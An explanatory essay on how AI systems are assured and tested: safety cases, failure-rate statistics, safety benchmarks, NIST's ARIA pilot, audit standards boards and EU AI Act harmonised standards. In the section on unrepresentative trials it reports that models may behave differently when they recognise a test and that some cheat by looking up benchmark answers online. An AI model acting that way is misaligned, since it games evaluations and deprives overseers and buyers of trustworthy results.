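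An independent assessor is the usual remedy, and it worked in the example. But assessors may be less independent than they appear. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) cite research on early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the supposedly external assessor, defined the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The city would do better to appoint the assessor itself, and to pay for attempts to refute the case as well as a review of the documents.

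A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and that they had missed the dangers that led to the fire.

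Defenders can fairly reply that this was a badly made safety case, and that bad accounts at some companies are no reason to give up accounting. But AI makes the problem harder, because a developer that updates its software every month has to work out each time which evidence still holds. It will be tempted to change only the version number on the safety case's cover.

The objection from unknown risks is harder to answer. Engineers developed safety cases for mature technology whose hazards they understood fairly well. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a safety case for frontier AI may create a false sense of safety, because the risks are numerous and hard to model. The shuttle's case is manageable because the shuttle does one thing on one street. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits, and so far Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used safety cases or similar arguments only for specific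 risks. This is a good reason to keep the top claim narrow. A developer that argues only that its model will not help a beginner make a nerve agent can at least list most of the ways that claim might be wrong.

There is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents. The British nuclear, railway and offshore oil industries all use them, but they also have inspectors and strict licences or permits, so nobody can tell from their accident records how much the safety cases contribute. Researchers could test whether safety cases help engineers find faults by giving several teams the same design with faults planted in it. Half the teams would write a safety case, the other half would spend the same time on hazard analysis and testing, and the researchers would count how many faults each group found.

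## What test results show about a system in use

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from tests, such as the shuttle's 300 braking trials. A test of the hospital's triage tool has an advantage over a certificate for its supplier, because somebody has run the tool and looked at what it did. The supplier might report that the tool recognised 98% of urgent cases, but the hospital can use that number only if it knows which version the supplier tested, which cases it used, and what counted as recognising an urgent one.

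### What a test method has to fix

A standard test method should let two laboratories test the same product and get nearly the same result. For a language model, they have to agree on much more than the model's name:

| What to fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Version and provider | Two cloud companies run the same model with different numerical precision, which changes its abilities |
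| Settings | The laboratory lets the model reason for longer than the hospital will |
| Data | The supplier tests the tool on the cases it used to adjust it |
| Scoring | One laboratory counts "see a doctor today" as recognising an emergency and another does not |
| Permitted variation | Nobody can tell whether a drop from 98% to 97% is a fault or chance |

Most of these points appear in *Best Practice* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the US, the UK and the EU.

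Permitted variation is especially hard to set for AI. A model's "temperature" setting controls how randomly it picks words. The International Network warns that outputs vary even when testers set it to zero, for example because of how the provider batches requests. Testers therefore have to run each case several times and decide how to combine the results.

That decision can change the score a lot. Suppose the triage tool gets a difficult case right in 80% of attempts, and the laboratory makes three independent attempts:

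- The chance that at least one is right is $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%.
- The chance that most are right is 89.6%.
- The chance that all three are right is $0.8^3$, or 51.2%.

A nurse sees only one answer, so the relevant figure for the hospital is the 80% success rate on a single attempt. The 99.2% chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds would be useful to a programmer who can check them and keep one that works.

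Evaluators also have to set aside some test cases for the final result. The International Network suggests using a handful of cases to explore, 70–80% to adjust the instructions and settings, and the rest only for the final result. It calls adjusting a system on the final test cases "one of the most common and consequential mistakes".

The results of even a careful test can soon be out of date. If a hospital's supplier changes the model every month and a test takes six weeks, each result will describe a version the hospital no longer uses.

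The network's guidance builds on a draft that NIST announced in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers choosing and running benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks with a scoring method, and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and concedes that automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers drew the agency's attention to their work on how reliable AI agents are. In November, NIST released another draft, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on measuring how much AI improves what people can do.

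The International Network leaves the interpretation of results out of its guidance, so it sets no pass mark.

### What safety benchmarks measure

A reproducible test can still measure the wrong thing. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recorded which kinds of risk each one covers, how it quantifies them, and how that number relates to real-world harm.

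The study found that 170 of the benchmarks (81%) test only for familiar risks with prepared triggers, such as known tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Another 33 test for new variants of anticipated risks. Five cover problems that researchers know about but seldom treat as safety issues, such as a change in the kind of data a model receives. Only two test for risks that nobody has foreseen.

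For 79% of the 210 benchmarks, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. On a pass-fail benchmark, a triage tool loses the same mark for leaving a stroke patient waiting as for sending a patient with a sprained ankle to the front of the queue. Most of the benchmarks (68%) also use exchanges of one question and one answer, whereas a nurse using the tool may add information and ask again.

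Yu and colleagues sorted the benchmarks by hand and treat their exact counts as a rough guide. The imbalance is large enough that reclassifying a few disputed benchmarks would not change the overall finding.

They also show how to bring a benchmark score closer to real use. For requests that a model ought to refuse, they calculate

$$\text{harmful answers per query}=(1-\text{refusal rate})\times\text{share of such requests among all queries}$$

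In one benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of requests for hateful or toxic content. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of queries and hateful or toxic ones 0.14%. Multiplying the share of requests the model didn't refuse by their share of queries gives about 1 harmful answer per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 for hateful or toxic content, even though the refusal rates are similar. This assumes that the model refuses real requests as often as those in the benchmark, which is doubtful if real users phrase them differently.

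A second example concerns teenagers who ask chatbots for help with their mental health. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt that caused injury, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave answers that fell below the researchers' standard for a good response 12.5% of the time. Yet the researchers estimate about 14 times as much potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol, largely because they assume that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The harm estimate can help a regulator decide which company to look at first, but the 12.5% rate is more useful to a parent choosing a chatbot for one child.

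Both estimates rest on assumptions about how often teenagers have such conversations. The grading is also uncertain, because a language model marked the answers, and its marks exactly matched an expert's on only 77% of a sample of 30.

Yu and colleagues conclude that current benchmarks are an inadequate basis for claiming that a deployed system is safe. That seems right, but they go too far in suggesting that a benchmark's failure rate be treated as a lower bound on the risk in deployment. A benchmark made up of clever attacks may well produce more failures than ordinary use does. Whether the failure rate overstates or understates the risk depends on how the test cases differ from real ones, and a buyer has to find out how they differ before adding a safety margin.

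### No failures in 1,500 trials

Suppose the hospital avoids these problems by testing the tool on urgent cases from its own records, and the tool misses none of them. The tool could still miss some emergencies in use, and a short calculation shows how high its miss rate could plausibly be.

Let $p$ be the share of urgent patients the tool misses and $n$ the number of urgent cases in the test. If the cases are representative and independent, the chance of no misses is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

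$$(1-p)^n=0.05$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The shuttle could therefore have passed all 300 trials and still fail to stop for 1 pedestrian in 100, even on a street without vans. A hospital that tolerates 2 missed patients per 1,000 urgent cases needs about 1,500 urgent cases without a miss to support the claim that its tool meets that standard. If the tool misses one, the upper limit on its miss rate rises to about $4.7/n$, and the hospital needs nearly 2,400 cases to support the same claim.

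The test can also reject good tools. A tool that misses 1 urgent patient in 1,000, half the hospital's limit, has a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 cases without a miss. To avoid rejecting most such tools, the hospital would have to use more cases and allow a few misses.

The 95% means that a tool with a failure rate exactly at the limit would produce a clean result only 5% of the time. The chance that a tool with a clean result is within the limit also depends on how good such tools usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%. If a supplier tests 20 versions with failure rates exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one produces a clean result. A buyer should therefore ask for both the advertised test result and the total number of tests the supplier ran.

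### When the trials are not like real use

The 3/n rule assumes that the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the tool will meet. Suppose only 30 of the 1,500 test cases involve patients with unusual symptoms, but such patients make up 20% of the urgent cases on the ward. The tool missed none of the 30, but it could still miss nearly 10% of such patients in use. Those misses alone could add as much as 1.9 percentage points to the overall failure rate, more than nine times the hospital's limit. Adding another 10,000 typical patients to the test would not lower that figure.

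The trials also have to be independent. A hospital could easily get 1,500 cases by having a language model reword each of 50 real patient notes 30 times. But if the tool nearly always gives the same answer to different wordings of a note, those cases provide little more information than the original 50, and the upper limit is close to 6% instead of 0.2%.

Scoring mistakes also weaken the result. If the grader notices only 80% of the misses, the chance of a clean report is $(1-0.8p)^n$, and the upper limit becomes $3/(0.8n)$. For 1,500 cases that is 0.25%, which is above the hospital's limit.

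The hospital can correct the sample or the arithmetic in these examples, but it can do less about a model that behaves differently during a test. The International Network warns that this may happen when the input contains signs of an evaluation, and that a model may recognise a test without its output showing this. Some models also cheat, for example by looking up a benchmark's answers online. Repeating the test does not solve either problem, because the same problem affects every trial.

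NIST's AI 800-3 report separates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions they represent. It uses results from 22 AI models on three benchmarks to show how a statistical model can estimate the wider figure and its uncertainty. This estimate is more useful than a bare score, but the hospital still has to judge whether that wider population resembles the questions that arise with its own patients, which can't be calculated from the benchmark data.

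### An emotion detector that passed

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) describes a small Austrian project that tested one system against detailed criteria. The system was the software for RIOT, an interactive art installation in which a visitor stands in front of a film while a webcam records their face. The software classifies the visitor's expression as anger, fear, calm or surprise, and the plot changes accordingly.

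The assessment used a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue works like a long questionnaire about one AI application and covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. The assessor collects evidence on each criterion and uses it to argue that the system is trustworthy.

Nobody maintained RIOT's original software any more, so Autischer and colleagues first built a copy to serve as a baseline. Its documented accuracy was 53.88%, about twice what guessing among four emotions would achieve. Further testing showed that its average confidence, the score it attached to its chosen answer, was only about 27%. With four options, the top score cannot fall below 25%, so nearly all the scores must have been close to the minimum, which the accuracy figure did not show. The baseline's data also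 had no labels for age, race or gender, which made it impossible to check for fairness.

They then built a larger model, added a third collection of photographs, labelled the people in them by group, and simulated poor lighting and head coverings. The new model gave these results:

| Measure | Result | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 68.19% | Above the 60% minimum |
| Average confidence | 78.7% | Improved |
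| Accuracy for women and men | 69.78% and 66.22% | Acceptable gap |
| Largest gap between racial groups | 7.85 percentage points | Acceptable |
| Accuracy on blurred pictures | 54.89% | Acceptable, since the installation can control blur |
| Accuracy for people aged 70 and over | 45.61% | Known limitation |

Autischer and colleagues concluded that the new model met the catalogue's requirements for reliability and fairness. They did not assess the other four dimensions. Some of those carried the same medium level of risk, but they had no time to cover them. They were also assessing their own system, and they point out that an independent assessor would have provided additional validation.

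The result for older people shows how much a verdict depends on where the system is used. Autischer and colleagues could not find more training pictures of people over 70, and accepted the low accuracy for this group because older people are not the installation's main audience. If the software misreads a 75-year-old visitor, the film continues in an odd way. They say the problem would have to be solved before the software could be certified for other uses. A care home that saw only the words "meets the requirements for fairness" would not know that the software misreads most people of its residents' age.

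The confidence figure deserves more scrutiny than it gets in the paper. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time, so average confidence should roughly equal accuracy. Here, average confidence is 78.7% and accuracy is 68.19%. If both figures come from the same test pictures, the new model is overconfident by about 10.5 percentage points. Its average confidence is almost identical to its accuracy on its training pictures, 78.75%. This would fit a model that is as confident about new faces as about the faces it was trained on, although the confidence figure may itself come from the training pictures.

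The baseline had the opposite fault: it was right far more often than its scores implied. Its low confidence is more directly a sign that the scores were of little use, although Autischer and colleagues take it as a sign that the answers were not dependable. Their rebuilt version has a smaller mismatch, but it is probably more dangerous because it is overconfident. Suppose a triage tool sends a case to a nurse whenever its confidence is below 75%. An overconfident tool would fail to send some cases that a nurse should see, which is worse than wasting the nurse's time with unnecessary cases, as an underconfident tool would.

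A proper check would group the answers by confidence and compare the accuracy of each group. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of whether confidence matches performance in its list for assessors. An assessor who checks only whether confidence has risen could give a higher rating to a model that has become worse.

The improvement in accuracy is also hard to measure exactly, because the two models were tested on different collections of pictures. Still, the catalogue was a useful guide to development, because it led the team to look for weaknesses that the original accuracy figure did not show and to publish the ones they could not fix.

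### NIST's ARIA pilot

Autischer and colleagues tested their model on stored photographs, without visitors in front of the film. NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme includes tests in which people use the application. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels of testing for each application. In model testing, evaluators run prepared prompts to confirm what the application can do. In red teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it as they ordinarily might.

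*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The pilot had three scenarios, each a harmless substitute for a more serious risk. A TV guide had to avoid giving away plots, much as other systems must protect private information. A meal planner had to respect users' diets and preferences, and a travel planner had to avoid confidently stating falsehoods.

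Testers filled in questionnaires and trained annotators judged the conversations. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more doubt about whether the application does its job reliably. The overall score is the highest of the three levels. NIST (2025) published these results for three of the applications:

| Level | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
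|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The columns do not show which application is best, because each one did a different task and NIST had not yet calculated the uncertainty. Within its own column, the TV guide looked fairly good on the prepared prompts used in model testing and worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did badly on the prompts and much better with users. A buyer who saw only the model testing would have been too optimistic about the TV guide and perhaps too pessimistic about the meal planner.

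*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) offers three possible explanations for the meal planner's results. Users may have overlooked faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real meal planning. All eight prompts were about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, including a request for a version that was "the more raw, the better". The explanations have very different implications. If users overlook nuts in a recipe, for example, their satisfaction does not show that the planner is safe.

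NIST's more detailed scores give the first explanation some support. In the field tests of the meal planner, the risk score was 3.56 based on annotators' judgements but only 2.03 based on users' answers. However, 3.56 is far below 6.30, so overlooked faults are unlikely to explain the whole difference. Greenberg and colleagues also warn that the high scores came from small samples.

The result also depends on how the scores are combined. If NIST had averaged the three levels instead of taking the highest, the meal planner would have scored 4.2 instead of 6.3. Taking the highest is more cautious, but the result can then depend on a handful of bad prompts.

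Human judgement left some doubt too. Across the pilot, annotators gave 741 answers on whether an application had broken its rules, and 111 were "unable to determine". If people reading a transcript sometimes cannot tell whether a chatbot gave away a TV plot, they will not find it easy to tell whether a triage tool gave unsafe advice.

The field tests also only approximated real use. Testers were asked to suppose that they wanted to plan a meal, and they didn't have to act on the plan. A hospital could get closer to real use by adapting the design. It could run past cases through its triage tool, ask staff to try to mislead it, and then let nurses use it on a shift while doctors continue to make their own decisions. This would test the hospital's configuration of the tool with its own staff, which matters because Epic's sepsis model performed so differently across hospitals.

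NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using the programme for certification. A NIST official told the trade publication GovCIO Media that later versions would let agencies and industries adapt the scores to their own risk tolerances (*NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*).

### Keeping tests up to date

If a committee turned any of these tests into a standard, the test might soon be obsolete. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, argue that static standards for auditing AI are "actively harmful" as well as insufficient. They point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model and the ability to read and create images. An audit designed for the original product would have missed most of what the later one could do.

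New uses can appear even if the model stays the same. In 2023, programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a text model to pursue multi-step plans. Earlier audits had not tested for this ability because people had assumed that such models lacked it.

Manheim and colleagues describe two further weaknesses of published tests. The questions may leak into the next model's training data, and the model then scores well because it was trained on them. If a standard sets a maximum risk score, companies also have a financial incentive to get as close to it as they can.

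Keeping test questions secret partly protects against leaks. In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that grades models on data kept only for that purpose (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). It will begin with models that process both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. But a secret test can still measure outdated risks, and outsiders cannot check it for mistakes.

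Manheim and colleagues want a permanent audit standards board that keeps revising audit methods. They model it partly on the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which sets US accounting standards and issues guidance when new questions arise. Companies, auditors, regulators and the public would all take part, and expert working groups would handle particular uses such as medicine. The board would combine broad principles with some minimum rules, and auditors would examine both how a company develops its systems and the finished product.

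They also want auditors to report the failures they find, even if the company has since corrected them. Suppose an auditor discovers that the triage tool misses strokes, and the supplier fixes those cases before the report comes out. If the report left out the fault, readers wouldn't know that the supplier's own tests had missed it, and similar faults may remain.

If a permanent board changed the test every few months, buyers could not easily compare a tool that passed in March with one that passed in September, because the two would have met different requirements. The board could keep some questions the same, but those would be the most likely to leak.

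Industry influence is another difficulty, because the companies whose products would have to pass the tests have much of the expertise needed to write them. Manheim and colleagues concede that a board would not by itself prevent those companies from capturing the process. The Financial Accounting Standards Board had existed for almost three decades when Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Accountants could at least measure everything in dollars, while AI auditors have no comparable unit.

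The amount of work could also be too much for a board. In a draft on its own measurement work, NIST says it does not believe one metric could measure all AI, and that it could not address every application and setting even with great effort. The proposed working groups would have the same problem and a smaller institution to support them, unless governments or companies paid for a very large one.

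The case against static standards is also weaker than Manheim and colleagues suggest, because some parts of a test go out of date faster than others. A list of known attacks may be out of date within months, but evaluators will still need to record the version, keep the final test cases separate, check the graders and report the uncertainty. The 3/n rule will not change with the next model either. A standards committee could keep these procedures unchanged for years and leave a smaller, faster group to replace the test questions.

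Neither group would necessarily decide how many missed patients are acceptable. Manheim and colleagues want audits to establish the facts and leave it to regulators and lawmakers to turn them into requirements.

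## How European law links standards to individual systems

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems, and suppliers can use certain standards as evidence that a system meets them. Most of the requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

Suppose the housing office with the benefits assistant is in an EU city. The assistant is high-risk because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes helping public authorities decide who is eligible for essential benefits. The duties for systems on this list will apply from 2 December 2027.

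### From legal requirement to CE mark

| Step | Who acts | What it means for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | EU lawmakers | Broad duties on risk management, data, documentation, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Harmonised standards | CEN and CENELEC write them, the Commission decides whether to cite them | Detailed methods that the supplier may follow or replace with its own |
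| Technical file | Supplier | Evidence that this assistant meets the requirements |
| Conformity assessment | Supplier, through "internal control" | A check of the file, the quality management system and the development process |
| Declaration and CE mark | Supplier | A signed statement that the assistant conforms, and an entry in an EU database |
| Market surveillance | National authority | Power to inspect the file, test the assistant and order changes or withdrawal |

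The technical file describes a particular system in much more detail than a management certificate does. It must identify the version of the assistant and describe its intended purpose, training data and test results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the file to demonstrate that the system complies and to give authorities the information they need to assess compliance. If the assistant runs on another company's language model, the two companies must agree in writing on the information and technical access the assistant's supplier needs.

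Under internal control, the supplier assesses itself, so the CE mark is the supplier's own statement that the assistant meets EU law. Nobody outside the company has to examine the assistant before the sale, even though its errors could cause a family to lose its flat.

The hospital's triage tool would probably follow a different procedure. It is also on the high-risk list, but it is likely to be a medical device, and medical-device law usually requires a notified body for software of this kind. Where both laws apply, the supplier must follow the medical-device procedure and include the AI Act's requirements in it. The notified body examines the technical file as well as the quality system, and must run its own tests if the supplier's are unsatisfactory. PIP's certifier, by contrast, had no general duty to examine the implants. Apart from products like this, only biometric systems, such as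 face recognition, can need a notified body under the Act.

Some product laws let manufacturers skip assessment by a notified body if they apply harmonised standards. For example, a toy might contain a high-risk AI system that prevents its battery from overheating. The manufacturer may assess the toy without a notified body only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for that system. The Commission has not yet cited a full set of such standards.

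The supplier has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the supplier did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Smaller updates need no new assessment, so the mark can stay on a version that differs from the one the supplier assessed. If the housing office makes a substantial modification, it becomes the provider and takes over these duties.

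The office itself must also assess the assistant's effects on fundamental rights before first using it, including who will be affected, how they could be harmed and how staff will oversee the software. This assessment considers the context in which the assistant will operate, but the CE mark does not depend on it. The supplier may have applied the mark before knowing that this city would use the assistant.

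### What the presumption shifts

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving a number. Without a harmonised standard, the assistant's supplier would have to justify its whole approach to an authority, including why it counted wrongful refusals, why 2,000 past claims were enough, and why it considered the result acceptable. If a suitable standard existed, the supplier could instead show that it had followed the relevant clauses.

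This is the presumption of conformity. In its 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission wrote that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Bisconti and Galisai more carefully say that the supplier still has to comply, but the burden of evidence shifts. An authority that doubts that the assistant complies would have to show that the supplier misapplied the standard, that the standard does not cover the requirement, or that the assistant fails the requirement anyway.

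The European Commission explains in its request for the standards that the presumption extends only to requirements covered by the cited standard, or by the cited parts of it. An annex to each standard matches its clauses to articles of the Act. If a standard covered overall accuracy but said nothing about checking whether errors fall mainly on disabled claimants, its users would get no presumption on that point. Bisconti and Galisai warn that vague matching weakens the presumption and makes lawsuits more likely.

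A member state or the European Parliament can formally object to a cited standard that turns out to be inadequate. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

Following standards is voluntary, and a supplier that uses another method can still prove that its system complies. A missing standard therefore doesn't show that a system is unsafe or illegal, but it leaves the supplier with more to explain and makes it harder for the housing office to compare suppliers' explanations.

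### Compliant systems that still present a risk

Under Article 82, a market surveillance authority may find that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The authority must then require the provider, or another responsible company or body, to remove the risk from every copy of the system supplied in the EU. The authority also informs the Commission, which reviews whether the measure is justified.

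Suppose the supplier has followed every applicable standard, and the assistant wrongly refuses 0.4% of eligible claimants in the supplier's tests. In a seaside city with many seasonal workers, whose income changes from month to month, the assistant wrongly refuses 4%. An authority could accept that the supplier had complied and still order the supplier to retrain the assistant or stop offering it for such claimants.

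Article 82 covers systems that conform to the rules but still present a risk, so conformity does not guarantee safety. The article also takes the final decision about acceptable risk away from the supplier. Under EU product law, a product presents a risk when the possible harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose and its normal or foreseeable use, and an authority can make that judgement for itself.

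However, authorities may rarely need Article 82, because the Act's requirements are so broad. In the seaside case, the authority could argue that the assistant never complied, because its training data did not suit the setting or its accuracy was not "appropriate". As standards become more precise, such arguments will be harder to make against a supplier that has followed them, so authorities will need Article 82 more often.

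The authority also has to discover the problem. A family that wrongly loses its rent support sees only its own decision. The pattern appears only when somebody compares many decisions, and by then the assistant may have been in use for months.

### What the Commission asked for

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by the European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), describes the standards that the Act needs. The brief found that existing international work on AI tends to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect people from AI systems. This difference is why the finance director and the tenants' association disagreed in the housing example.

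The JRC therefore asked for standards that focus on the product throughout its life, from the first design to updates after the sale. A document that contains only recommendations cannot support a presumption of conformity, so the standards need to set requirements. These should be clear and checkable, and should apply as far as possible to all sectors and types of AI system, with additions for particular sectors where necessary.

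Tamponi and colleagues reply that standards can hardly be both this general and this prescriptive. They think the Commission's formal 2023 request is more realistic. It allows specifications for particular fields and uses, and asks for at least a range of technical options that providers can choose from, with guidance on applying them.

Separating methods from limits resolves part of the disagreement. A general standard could require every supplier to report errors separately for each affected group, state the uncertainty and justify its error limit before testing. These strict requirements make sense for both rent support and medical triage. Only the permitted error rate would have to differ, and the JRC accepts that standards may not be able to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system.

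Tamponi and colleagues have a stronger case on robustness, where even the test method depends on how the system is used, as with their two disease classifiers. An instruction to "test against relevant disturbances" would apply to every system but leave the supplier with the difficult choice of which disturbances are relevant.

The Commission will have to take a position on this when it reviews the finished standards. Under its checklist, requirements must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests must be reproducible by others. In February 2025, about a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts then available. One of the main problems they found was the level of detail of the technical requirements.

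### EN 18286, the first cited standard

The first harmonised standard for the Act, EN 18286, concerns the supplier's organisation. It contains requirements and guidance for the quality management systems of organisations that provide AI systems in any sector, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026. The standard took effect on 14 October, after the Commission published Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which cites it. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

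EN 18286 supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system, including procedures for design, testing, data, risk management and incident reports. If the assistant's supplier follows the standard, authorities will presume that it meets the Article 17 duties that the standard covers. They will not presume that the assistant is accurate, that its training data are suitable or that caseworkers can oversee it properly.

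The Commission began with EN 18286, a standard for organisations, although the Commission's own checklist says that requirements should concern the design and properties of products rather than the company's competence or resources. The standard has to address the company because it supports Article 17, which places a duty on the company. EN 18286 might still make the assistant safer, but its citation does not show that a well-run company's product is safe.

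The Commission also decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was not sufficient for Article 17, finding basic differences in the meaning of "risk" and in the purpose of the management system. A supplier with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may already have many of the procedures it needs, but the certificate brings no presumption of conformity with Article 17.

This decision also limits a proposal by Bisconti and Galisai, who want European standards to import clauses from international ones where possible, so that companies working worldwide don't do the same work twice. Importing clauses is sensible for, say, record-keeping, but less suitable for treating risk if one document addresses risk to a company's objectives and the other addresses harm to tenants.

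### Acceptable risk in prEN 18228

The draft standard on risk management, prEN 18228, deals more directly with the assistant. CEN submitted it for comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* previews it. The draft covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and is not intended for managing risks to organisations. It takes its definition of risk from Guide 51.

A supplier would begin with the assistant's intended purpose, which includes the specific context and conditions of use. The supplier would then look for hazards and foreseeable misuse, estimate the risks, reduce them, test the result and judge the risk that remains. The draft has one process for setting limits on individual residual risks and another for the overall residual risk. The supplier would also have to keep collecting information after the sale.

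The draft requires providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". One provider might allow its assistant to wrongly refuse up to 0.5% of eligible claimants, and another might allow up to 2%. An annex covers the evidence for such criteria. Both providers could conform, but only if each gave adequate reasons for its limit.

The draft is still more useful than ISO/IEC 42001 to someone who wants to know about one system. Under the draft, a supplier has to describe a particular system and its context and set a limit that the system can fail to meet, which are the parts that a complete safety claim needs. An authority, or a buyer who gets to see the documents, can then dispute the claim. A city that tolerates only 0.5% will know to reject the second supplier.

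It is less clear what the presumption would cover. If the Commission cites the standard, the second supplier could argue that it followed the required process, so authorities must presume its risk management to be lawful. An authority could reply that 2% is not an acceptable risk, but it would then have to find a fault in the supplier's reasons or rely on Article 82. If the standard had set a fixed limit of 0.5%, one large enough test would have settled the dispute.

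### Later deadlines and missing standards

CEN and CENELEC missed their 30 April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. The European Union has since postponed the duties for most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons include the missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

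iTeh Standards lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date for the risk-management standard. The Commission needed about three months after EN 18286's adoption to cite it. At the same pace, the citation would come in early July 2027, five months before suppliers have to comply. That would leave little time to redesign an assistant that failed, and none of this allows for another delay.

The draft also depends on another unfinished document, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight, which it cites without a year of publication. Tamponi and colleagues list further planned documents, including specifications for computer vision and for software that processes language. In February, the Commission had no plans to write its own specifications in place of the standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It said it might issue guidance to fill gaps.

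Until the duties apply, a supplier's claim that its assistant is "AI Act compliant" can only mean that the supplier has prepared early for the high-risk rules. A CE mark may refer to another law. If the triage tool already has one, the mark probably shows that the supplier has declared that the tool conforms to medical-device law.

Older systems get further relief. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can continue to sell the same type and model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. It could avoid a conformity assessment by leaving the design alone, even if a redesign would make the rankings fairer. Few AI suppliers can leave their software unchanged for long, so the exemption may matter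 less than it first appears. (Systems intended for public authorities, like the benefits assistant, have to comply eventually even if nobody changes them.)

### Adding standards for each field

Bisconti and Galisai, who would leave the limits to sector standards, also propose a way to connect them to general, or horizontal, standards. The horizontal standards would contain "hooks" where a sector standard, or "profile", can insert its own measures and limits. For example, a horizontal standard might require tests of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A medical profile could then require a good match in every patient group, and a railway profile could set different limits using the same test. Laboratories could reuse their tools, and sectors would not have to invent their own methods.

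Tamponi and colleagues want each field's list of relevant disturbances to include the causes of those disturbances and possible remedies. They also want CEN and CENELEC to run a public repository of tests, benchmarks and good practice, where providers could suggest new methods and report their experience. The repository would be for information only, so following its contents would not bring a presumption of conformity. The standards bodies could update it faster than a standard and use it to see which standards need revision.

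For example, a profile for benefits software might require a test on at least 5,000 past claims and allow no more than 0.5% wrongful refusals overall and 0.8% in any large group of claimants (these numbers are invented). Both suppliers in the earlier example would then face the same limits, and the housing office could compare their results directly.

The obvious difficulty with profiles is the amount of work. The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, from education to border control, and most areas include several uses. The committee missed its deadline when it had only the general standards to write. Profiles would also overlap, since a system that decides who receives home care belongs to both health and welfare.

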